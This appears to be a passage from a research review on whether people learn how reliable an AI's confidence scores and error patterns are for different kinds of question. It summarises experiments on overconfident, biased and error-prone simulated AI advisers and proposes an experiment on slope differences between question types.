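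| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy of judgments, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People adapted well to the overconfident AI. They accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers in their first ten trials with it, but only 19 percent in the last ten.

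The reversed score was much harder. Participants began below chance because they trusted high scores, and 44 percent of them still judged at most 60 percent of answers correctly over the last 20 trials. In the other three conditions, fewer than 15 percent did that badly.

This task was unusually easy in one respect, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99 percent. The language models discussed earlier mostly had AUROCs between about 65 and 90 percent, so a user of a real AI gets much noisier feedback from each case.

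Feedback also affects how people respond to AI confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people guessed which city a photo showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. When its confidence averaged 80 percent and participants had no feedback on individual answers, only 26 percent recognised that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants feedback and told them about the overconfidence. This time 74 percent recognised it, but many then became too wary of the AI, and their final decisions were not significantly better.

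### A model with one slope for every question

To explain how people learn, Li and Steyvers let b (baseline trust) and w (sensitivity to confidence) in their log-odds formula change after each trial, using a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

change in b = r₁ × (outcome − belief)

change in w = r₂ × (outcome − belief) × log-odds(score)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the belief is the person's estimated probability that it was right. The learning rates r₁ and r₂ can differ, and each can also depend on whether the AI was right.

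According to the model fitted to their answers, people started with a belief of about 65 percent when the AI reported 50 percent confidence. The value of b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. In both conditions, w rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. These values imply that people ended up doubting the overconfident AI when it reported confidence below about 66 percent, and the underconfident AI when it reported confidence below about 29 percent. The best cutoffs were about 75 and 25 percent, respectively.

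People still treated the score as less informative than it was. In the standard condition, the AI was right on about 96 percent of trials with a score of 60 percent, but the fitted values of b and w imply that people put the chance of it being right at only about 80 percent.

With the reversed score, those who learned reached an average w of −2.15. Those who didn't learn ended at 0.01, so they had stopped using the score without learning to use it backwards. Ignoring the score would be the right response if it carried no information. But trusting a reversed score leads to more errors than trusting an uninformative one, so people might take longer to stop using an uninformative score.

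The model has one b and one w for all cases, which was enough for this experiment. It cannot represent a slope difference between types of question. Suppose an AI gives scores of 80 and 60 percent equally often to two equally common types:

| Chance that the AI is right | Score of 80% | Score of 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Type B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both types | 80% | 60% | 70% |

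Someone who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. When the score is 80 percent, the average prediction error is .9 − .8 = .1 on type A questions and .7 − .8 = −.1 on type B questions. These errors cancel, as do the errors at 60 percent. So if the learning rates for right and wrong answers are the same, b and w do not tend to change, however many mixed cases the person sees. The correct values of w are 2.24 for type A and 0 for type B.

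With a separate b for each type, the model could represent a difference in level between types. It would also need a separate w for each type to learn that the score is useful for type A and useless for type B.

The order of the cases also matters, because a run of type A questions would raise w and a run of type B questions would lower it. A person with a single w could then seem to have learned about both types while only following recent feedback. An experiment has to mix the types to rule this out.

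### Bad answers on one type of question

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether users treat types of question differently. Participants saw a question with an AI's answer and confidence score, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then found out whether the AI was right. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

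The AI normally got 70 percent of questions right. Its confidence scores were between 45 and 85 percent for right answers and between 20 and 55 percent for wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, although every answer with a score above 55 percent was right. Someone using the best possible rule to tell from the scores whether answers were right would judge about 91 percent of them correctly. People who saw only these normal answers judged 89 percent correctly.

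In the main experiment, one group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70 and 100 percent, then 45 more normal answers. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only normal answers.

Another experiment mixed maths and trivia questions, each labelled by type. The bad answers were all on maths questions for 31 people and all on trivia questions for another 31. Each person again saw 60 questions, probably in the same sequence of ten, five and 45, though Dhuliawala and colleagues don't restate the order for this version.

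After the bad answers, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other type. So people distinguished between the types, but their bets fell more than half as much on the other type, even though the AI had done nothing unusual on those questions. Bets averaged 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other.

This doesn't show that people can learn a lasting difference between types. If the sequence was the same as in the main experiment, the score was equally reliable on maths and trivia for the last 45 questions, so people who kept betting less on the affected type were reacting to a problem that had ended. Their caution may have been sensible, since they couldn't know the problem had ended, but it continues for a user whose AI gives unreliable confidence on one type of case.

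Average bets also can't show whether people read the score differently for each type. Two people might both start by betting 8 cents on answers with high scores and 6 cents on answers with medium scores. After some bad answers, one might bet 7 and 5 cents, and the other 6 cents on both. Their average bets have fallen by the same amount, but only the second person has stopped using the score.

The bets are also hard to interpret because people bet on their own judgment and not directly on the AI. Someone who had concluded that confident maths answers were always wrong could have bet 10 cents against each of them. That person would have greatly changed how they used the score, but the average bet would make this look like high trust.

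How much people bet and how well they read the score can change separately. In a version with nine bad answers and one type of question, people judged 72 percent of answers correctly between the 19th and 40th questions and 84 percent after that. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

Dhuliawala and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could compare users' bets at high and low confidence scores for each type of question. This would show whether users briefly changed how they read the score, but not whether they can learn a lasting difference in how strongly the score affects their bets on each type.

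### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

The same kind of carry-over appears when an AI's accuracy actually differs between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for three tasks. It was right 30 percent of the time at finding grammar errors, 60 percent at planning travel and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures.

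Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the right answer. They also estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If one person's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher than another's, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher on average. Some of this could be because people who trust AI more in general give higher estimates throughout. But when Biswas and colleagues left the earlier estimate out of the analysis, the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate. General attitudes are unlikely to explain this second result, because the order of the tasks was random.

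Biswas and colleagues treat carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. The AI was the same each time, and a user might reasonably expect a system that is good at one task to be better than average at another. In this experiment, though, that expectation was misleading, because accuracy averaged 45 percent on the task after the 90 percent one and 75 percent on the task after the 30 percent one.

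People were also slow to correct their estimates. Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. The researchers used these answers to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief, and how far Bayes' rule would move it after each trial:

Bayesian change = (outcome − current Bayesian estimate) / (n₀ + t)

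Here t is the number of outcomes seen so far, and n₀ is the strength of the initial belief, expressed as a number of past cases. In the main analysis, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only .52 times as far as the rule required. Other ways of handling unusable answers gave figures between .47 and .49.

For example, suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70 percent, held as firmly as if it came from ten past cases. The AI then gets three of ten answers right. Bayes' rule would bring the estimate down to 50 percent, but someone updating at the observed rate would only come down to about 60 percent. People may update somewhat faster than this, because errors in measuring n₀ would tend to make them look less responsive than they are.

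Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate and less likely when they were confident in themselves. A user who moves from a task where the AI is strong to one where it is weak may therefore rely on it too much for a while, even with feedback after every case.

All of this concerns level differences. The experiment had no confidence score, so it can't show whether people also carry over what they learn about a score from one type of question to another. If they do, someone who finds an AI's confidence very informative on coding questions might at first read it the same way on legal questions.

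### Advisers whose confidence differs

A slope difference between advisers has been studied, although not one between types of question.

In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. Participants estimated the direction of moving dots and gave their confidence. They then saw an adviser's estimate and confidence, and could revise their own estimate.

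Two of the advisers matched the participant in accuracy and average confidence, but one adviser's confidence correlated at about .7 with whether it was right, and the other's at about 0. The two advisers therefore differed almost only in slope. In the first experiment, participants had to learn this difference from feedback over 54 trials with each adviser.

People adjusted to the different advisers, which generally made their decisions more accurate, but much less accurate than they could have been. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual decisions. Both problems persisted in the second experiment, even though participants could read descriptions of the advisers. These conclusions cover all seven advisers, some of whom differed in accuracy or average confidence, so they may not apply equally well to the two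 advisers with different slopes.

If the same thing happens with types of question, a user could know that an AI's confidence means little on legal questions and still be swayed by a high score on one of them. But advisers are probably easier to tell apart than types of question. Participants knew that the advisers behaved differently, and they dealt with one at a time, so they could adjust to each new adviser without remembering how to read the previous one.

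Keeping track of two advisers at once seems difficult even when they differ only in level. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched pairs of fictional advisers say which of two pictures showed an alien and how sure they were. Participants saw 120 trials per pair and learned the true answer after each one. They then made 60 bets on trials where the two advisers disagreed, with no other information and no feedback.

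In the key comparisons, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident. The best strategy was to correct each adviser's stated confidence and then follow the one more likely to be right. For instance, an underconfident adviser could be the better choice despite sounding slightly less sure.

People's choices did not follow this strategy. They had noticed calibration to some extent, because more confident advisers had more influence only when they were also calibrated. The result looks worse than the one with a single overconfident AI, but the tasks differed. People had to compare two corrected scores instead of judging one answer, and the confidence scale used words instead of numbers.

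In two other experiments, the reliability of an AI's confidence varied from case to case, but no visible feature of a case showed participants when to trust it, so they had no rule to learn. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with advice from an AI. On eight puzzles, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, its confidence was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

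The moderator in the other experiment was the player's own confidence. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess whether a card drawn from a pile was red or black. Players saw some of the pile and then an AI's confidence that the card was red. For one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that, at any given level of AI confidence, players tended to feel surer of red when red was less likely.

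When their first guess was poor, players in this group were at least 15 percentage points less likely than players in two comparison groups to switch to the best guess. The AI was equally well calibrated overall for all three groups. This shows that a hidden interaction can make a calibrated score less useful. However, the game lasted only 24 rounds, and the study didn't measure whether players learned to correct for the problem.

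### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave one AI a score that was informative on one visible type of question and uninformative on another throughout, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. It would not be hard to run. Participants could judge a simulated AI on two labelled types of question, mixed at random, with feedback after each answer. One group would have the slope difference from the earlier example, and two other groups would provide comparisons:

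| Chance that the AI is right | Type A, score of 80% | Type A, score of 60% | Type B, score of 80% | Type B, score of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning for both types | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Level difference | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Slope difference | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

If the four combinations of type and score are equally common, the AI is perfectly calibrated overall in all three groups and gets 70 percent of answers right. In the notation of the flu example, β is .1 and γ is 0 for the level difference, while β is 0 and γ is .1 for the slope difference. The two differences are the same size, so if people learned the level difference better, it could not be because the slope difference was smaller. The group with no difference between types would show how often people see a difference that isn't there.

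Asking people only whether each answer is right or wrong would not work, because someone who ignored the interaction could do just as well, as in the simpler flu tasks. Participants need a reason to care how likely each answer is to be right.

One solution is to let participants accept an answer or pass. Accepting a right answer could earn 10 cents, accepting a wrong one could cost 30 cents, and passing could cost nothing. Accepting would then earn money on average only when the answer is more than 75 percent likely to be right. A person who used the score but ignored the type would accept every answer with a score of 80 percent and earn an average of 4 cents per four questions. Accepting only the type A answers with that score would earn an average of 6 cents. These figures are the same for the level and slope groups, so the groups have an equal incentive to learn.

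Choices alone would still be ambiguous, because someone in the slope group might accept only high-scoring type A answers if they wrongly believed that the AI was better at type A in general. The researchers should also ask participants how likely the AI is to be right at each score for each type. A person who had learned the slope difference would give estimates about 40 points apart for the two type A scores and nearly equal estimates for the two type B scores. Someone who ignored the type would give estimates 20 points apart for both types.

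The experiment would have to be longer than most existing ones. Even a person who kept a perfect tally of every outcome would need about 76 cases before the slope difference was twice its standard error, which is more than the 50 trials in Li and Steyvers or the 60 in Dhuliawala and colleagues. The 400 trials of the flu experiments would allow for much slower learning.

The results would also help distinguish between accounts of how people learn. The configural-cue model predicts that people will learn the level difference three times as fast as the slope difference. If people instead learn a separate rule for each type of question, they might learn both differences equally fast.

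## Whether users learn which cases an AI gets wrong

Other experiments leave out the confidence score and test whether people can learn which cases an AI gets wrong. People can learn this when they get feedback after every decision and the errors follow a short, exact rule. They do much worse when the AI also makes occasional mistakes on other cases, as nearly every real AI does.

People need little experience to learn how good an AI is overall, if they get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI in five conversations. In one condition the AI always argued for the right answer, and in another it always argued for the wrong one. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful AI 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful AI 21 percent.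 Without that feedback, the helpful AI persuaded people 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent.

A single number describes each of those AIs. To learn where an AI fails, a user also has to notice what its errors have in common.

### The error boundary

An error boundary is the rule that separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function f(x, h(x)), where x is the case and h(x) is the AI's answer, that is true if the answer is correct and false if it isn't. Users build their own version of this rule from the features they can see. Where their version differs from the actual boundary, they accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

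Bansal and colleagues single out three properties that could make the rule for when an AI errs easier or harder to learn. One is how simple the rule is. If a hospital AI errs only on older patients with high blood pressure, the rule has one combination of two conditions. The rule is more complex if the AI also errs on younger patients with low blood pressure, because that adds a second combination.

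Another property of an error boundary is its randomness, which is zero if the AI is always wrong on one side and always right on the other. Real boundaries are more random, partly because some outcomes are unpredictable and partly because AI developers often accept a few errors to get a model that works better on new cases. The user may also have access to fewer features than the AI. Two patients can then look identical to a doctor but differ in the data the AI uses, so the AI's errors seem random to the doctor even if they follow a strict rule.

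The third property, the number of visible features, belongs to the task. With n two-valued features, there are 2n(n − 1) possible combinations of two conditions, so the rule has 12 candidates with three features and 180 with ten.

### Learning an AI inspector's mistakes

To test these properties, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

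Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition and gave them feedback after every choice. A randomly generated rule determined whether an object was defective, but workers did not need to learn it. They could earn a high score only by learning when the AI, called Marvin, was wrong.

On average, workers got closer to the best possible earnings as they played. One of them faced a version in which Marvin was wrong only about small circles. This worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on all small circles. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

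"Small circles" is an interaction, because size matters only if the object is a circle. But each feature is also informative by itself. If all four combinations of size and shape are equally common, then size, shape and their combination each have a validity of .25 in the notation of the flu example. A worker who notices only that small objects are risky has learned something useful. In a pure slope difference, however, the type of case is not informative by itself.

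Workers earned less when they had to learn two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Here the shape determines whether to check colour or size, much like the configural indicator that helped flu participants. But the assembly-line game rewarded learning even a single combination, while the simpler flu tasks gave no reward for learning the interaction.

Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features rose. For a given number of features, though, workers did better when the one combination that described the AI's errors had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because the errors become more specific, as with "small red circles" compared with "small circles". So the length of a rule is only a rough guide to how hard it is to work with.

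Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers from all these results to remove people who weren't trying, but this also removed people who tried and failed to learn. The share of all users who would discover such a rule is therefore probably lower than in these results.

### Errors on both sides of the boundary

Bansal and colleagues then made Marvin's errors less predictable. The table lists the four versions and the average gain from accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from the payoffs. "Inside" means the object fits the description of Marvin's errors.

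| Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Gain from accepting inside | Gain from accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time to 100 percent. In the last version, it stayed close to 50 percent, even after the researchers excluded the worst quarter of workers.

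The payoffs could explain this result even if people can learn a boundary with errors on both sides. Accepting an answer was worthwhile only if it was more than 80 percent likely to be right. Marvin was right 85 percent of the time outside the boundary, which is just above that threshold. A worker who had learned exactly where most errors fell, but thought that Marvin was right on 78 percent of the other objects, would sensibly have pressed the button every time. Doing so would have cost only 1 cent per object outside the boundary, compared with 4 cents in the other versions.

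Asking workers how likely Marvin was to be right about each kind of object would have separated caution from a failure to learn.

*Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a dissertation, describes a companion study in the same game. Randomness lowered earnings there too, and errors on both sides lowered them much more than errors on one side. Workers who misunderstood Marvin's errors, or were unsure about them, earned the least. The study also tested updates to the AI, and earnings fell when a more accurate version made new mistakes on objects that workers had learned to trust it with. This is good evidence that workers had learned something about particular kinds of object, since general trust in Marvin should have served them better after it improved.

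### How a realistic case compares

In the earlier 2,000-question example, answers with a score of 90 percent were wrong for 40 percent of the minority type and 6.7 percent of ordinary questions. Suppose that Marvin makes errors on both sides and that 10 percent of the objects fall inside the boundary, matching the minority type's share of questions. A user who sees 100 cases can then expect the following:

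| | Marvin, errors on both sides | AI answers with a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable cases | 10 | 10 |
| Errors on unreliable cases | 8.5 | 4 |
| Errors on other cases | 13.5 | 6 |
| Share of errors on unreliable cases | 39% | 40% |

In both situations, most errors fall outside the unreliable type, so reviewing the AI's mistakes doesn't immediately reveal the pattern. But users of the real AI have fewer than half as many mistakes to learn from as Marvin's users did. Marvin was also nearly always wrong inside the boundary, while the real AI is right on most minority questions, so its users can easily dismiss its errors on them as bad luck.

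The incentive to learn is also small. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting every answer with a score of 90 percent would earn an average of 2 cents per answer. Rejecting those on minority questions would raise the average to 2.4 cents.

Real differences can be even smaller. The gap of 5 percentage points between high-confidence answers in English and Tamil is far harder to notice than Marvin's gap of 70. But Tamil has a more obvious label than a small circle does, so a user can at least suspect from the start that the language matters.

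The assembly-line game showed no confidence scores, so it tested only differences in level. Bansal and colleagues note that a user's idea of when an AI errs could also include its confidence. A rule like "wrong when the score is high and the question is about law" has the same form as "wrong when the object is small and a circle". The game's results make it plausible that people could learn such a rule if it had no exceptions. But users would have to overcome their expectation that a high score means the answer is probably right, and no worker in the game began with a similar belief about small circles.

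### Which kind of mistake the AI makes

Few researchers have compared how different patterns of AI errors affect users, as *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, points out. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) made one useful comparison in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, with 58 participants who already knew their task. They were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled.

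Players first judged 60 videos alone. They then judged 40 with an AI's recommendation and feedback on the right answer, followed by 40 with the AI but no feedback. The AI was right on 30 of every 40 videos for every player, but the researchers gave each player's AI one of three patterns of errors. At the end, the researchers asked players which kind of vessel the AI got wrong more often. The table leaves out players whose answers are missing.

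| AI errors per 40 videos | Said "stalled" | Said "equal" | Said "flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on stalled, 5 on flowing | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 on stalled, 1 on flowing | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 on stalled, 9 on flowing | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Only 9 of the 33 people with a lopsided AI gave the right answer. Most people with the balanced AI correctly answered "equal", but so many others also gave that answer that it is poor evidence of learning. When Inkpen and colleagues asked players whether they knew what types of errors the AI was making, 72 percent were unsure or said no.

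Some players may have noticed the pattern. Of the 12 players with a lopsided AI who thought it made one kind of error more often, 9 chose the right kind. With so few people, that could easily be luck.

Players couldn't use this pattern directly, because they didn't know whether a vessel had stalled until after they made the decision. They could see the AI's recommendation, though. With the AI that made nine errors on flowing vessels, "stalled" was right 19 times out of 28 and "flowing" 11 times out of 12, so players mainly needed to double-check the AI when it said "stalled". To learn this, they had to work out from the AI's errors which of its answers to doubt, but the survey asked only about the errors.

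Players' decisions don't show whether they had learned that rule. They accepted wrong recommendations on 8 percent of all videos with the AI that gave too many false alarms about stalls, and on 13 percent with the AI that missed stalls. But before they had any help, players were already better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could spot those false alarms by watching the videos.

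After 40 cases with feedback, most players in the experiment still had little idea of the nine-to-one pattern. They might have learned it with more experience, since they saw only ten AI errors with feedback and were also trying to judge the videos themselves.

People may act on such a pattern even if they can't describe it. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) used a simulated task in which people avoided drone collisions with the help of an automated aid. They responded to its alarms more often when it tended to miss dangers than when it tended to give false alarms. They were also more willing to trust it when it stayed silent if it tended to give false alarms. Both adjustments make sense. For example, an aid that rarely gives false alarms is usually right when it sounds an alarm. This pattern is simple, though, because users can tell how far to trust the aid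 from whether the alarm sounds, without sorting cases into types.

### Mistakes on easy or hard tasks

Users expect an AI to fail on tasks that people find hard, so difficulty is a natural way for them to sort cases. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that expectation is wrong. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. The diagrams appeared roughly in order from easiest to hardest or the reverse, which made the pattern easier to notice.

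Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, it makes sense to bid 50 cents times the chance of success.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the same success rate they had just seen, bids would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. This benchmark is only approximate, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. Still, they seem to have lowered their bids too little as errors increased.

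People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen errors on complex diagrams bid 25 cents. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The average bids in this result can't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool got wrong. Someone who sees five errors, all on complex diagrams, and learns the pattern perfectly would bid nearly 50 cents on simple diagrams and nothing on complex ones. Someone who sees all five errors on simple diagrams and learns that pattern would do the opposite. Someone who remembers only that the tool failed half the time would bid 25 cents on everything. If the new diagrams are half simple and half complex, all three people would bid about 25 cents on average.

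To test whether users learned which diagrams the AI gets wrong, researchers would need to compare each group's bids on simple and complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they varied the difficulty of the new diagrams and released their data, so someone could make it. A group that bid less on complex diagrams might just be assuming that the AI does worse on harder ones. The group that saw errors on simple diagrams would provide a better test, because its members would have to bid more on the diagrams that look harder to show that they had learned.

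Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to be more damaging than errors on complex ones. They cite two earlier studies in which people thought an AI was less accurate after it failed on easy tasks. In their own experiment, errors on simple diagrams had a slightly worse effect on how useful people expected AI to be in general. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five errors on simple diagrams led to lower bids than five errors on complex ones. This finding was exploratory, but it would make sense if people who hear less about AI are more surprised when it fails at something easy.

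A surprising error may also lead people to overgeneralise. In the four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. A user who reacts this way will become more cautious about every case, including the many the AI handles well, and will have less reason to work out which ones it gets wrong.

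### Professionals and systems that fail in certain situations

Professionals might do better, but only if they use their knowledge to question the AI. They know which differences between cases matter, and they can often recognise a bad answer without knowing anything about the AI.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

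The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, so for these patients a high score was weak evidence that they had it. This resembles an unreliable confidence score, except that the score was the likelihood of a diagnosis rather than the likelihood that the AI was correct.

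| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |

These figures are for clinicians who saw predictions without explanations. The other half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the AI had used. For the biased model, the heatmaps could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in older patients. They reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

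The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that clinicians saw the two patients without AI predictions first. Fatigue or carelessness with the later patients can't explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy rose with the standard model in the same part of the study.

The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit from a standard one. If both effects stayed the same in practice, an AI biased in this way for about one patient in five would do as much harm as good. If such patients were rarer, the AI would help on average, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have no reason to look for the problem.

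This experiment shows that clinical training didn't protect clinicians from the AI's errors when they first encountered them. It can't show whether they would have learned to recognise the affected patients, since each clinician saw only three biased predictions. A hospital doctor might see hundreds, but feedback in hospitals is often slow or missing, and a diagnosis that the AI influenced may enter the patient's record as correct.

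Professionals may also be more reluctant to correct a mistake because they think an AI made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. Teachers who leave such grades uncorrected may be less likely to notice if the AI is repeatedly harsh on one kind of essay.

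However, Inkpen and colleagues cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people were less likely to follow an AI's recommendation when the risk score it displayed was wrong. People can evidently catch some wrong scores from what they know about the individual case. They can do this without knowing which kinds of case tend to have wrong scores, and it won't help when they have no better information than the AI.

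Automation researchers studied this question long before current AI. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers use an automated tool to help them spot aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Masalonis studied whether training could help the controllers adjust their trust in the tool to the situation.

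That design remains a good model for research on AI confidence because the failures have a cause that a professional can understand. In many other automation experiments, failures occur at random, so participants can learn only how often they happen. A controller who knows that the tool relies on flight plans can work out that it will perform poorly when a pilot ignores one, perhaps before seeing any errors. Users of a language model rarely have such a good explanation for why its confidence is reliable on one subject and not on another.

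Users can also adopt an AI's mistakes instead of learning to spot them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes this as acquiring the AI's biases and reports three experiments in a medical setting on whether warnings reduce it. A clinician who has acquired an AI's bias toward diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, for example, will see those diagnoses as correct. Without reliable feedback, seeing more cases would then increase the clinician's trust in the AI's least reliable predictions.

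## Whether unaided experience is enough to reveal an unreliable case type

It seems natural to expect users to work this out for themselves. Someone who uses an AI every day sees it succeed and fail, and should eventually notice that its confident answers go wrong on one kind of case. This argument has five premises:

1. The user meets enough cases of the unreliable type.
2. The user finds out whether the AI was right about them.
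3. The user considers the right moderator, meaning the feature that sets these cases apart.
4. The user learns how that feature changes the meaning of the score.
5. After forming a first impression, the user goes on seeing cases that could correct it.

All five have to hold for the same user. If each held for 80 percent of users, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third.

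### Meeting enough cases

In the 2,000-case example, the AI is right on only 60 percent of minority questions with a score of 90 percent. We can imagine an ideal observer who remembers every case and at first thinks the AI's accuracy on these questions is equally likely to be 90 percent, as the score implies, or 60 percent.

A wrong answer is four times as likely if the true figure is 60 percent, so it multiplies the odds of a problem by 4. A right answer multiplies them by two thirds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average evidence from each case is

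.6 × ln(.6/.9) + .4 × ln(.4/.1) = .31

An observer needs about 10 minority questions with a high score to reach odds of 20 to 1, or log odds of ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Only one decision in 20 involves such a question, so this takes about 190 decisions.

That is an average, and results vary a lot by chance. Four errors in the first ten cases would put the odds at 22 to 1, but three would leave them below 4 to 1. About 38 percent of observers would see three or fewer errors. Real users also don't know in advance which two accuracies to compare, and they forget cases.

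Still, someone who makes 20 decisions a day would meet enough cases in about two weeks. The premise that experience is enough is much weaker when the difference in reliability is small. In the language study described earlier, high-confidence answers were right 95 percent of the time in English and 90 percent in Tamil. An ideal observer would need about 145 high-confidence Tamil answers to reach the same odds.

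### Finding out whether the AI was right

People who aren't shown the correct answers may not notice even when an AI is always wrong. In two of their experiments, Jones and colleagues had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in only one of the two experiments. The table shows how often they adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

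| AI's record so far | Saw correct answers | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Jones and colleagues ran these experiments at different times, but a third experiment, which randomly assigned whether participants received feedback, showed the same pattern. Some participants in that experiment saw only a one-line answer from the AI, which is closer to an answer displayed with a score. With feedback, 25 percent of them adopted the answer of an AI that had always been right, and 6 percent adopted the answer of one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

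People often rejected the AI's wrong answers when they saw them. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But rejecting wrong answers didn't make them trust the AI less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

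The experiments were short, and participants weren't paid for correct answers, so motivated users might do better over months. Jones and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people did learn about human advisers without feedback. In one, people guessed the dates of historical events, so they could recognise an adviser whose guesses were absurd. In the other, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them.

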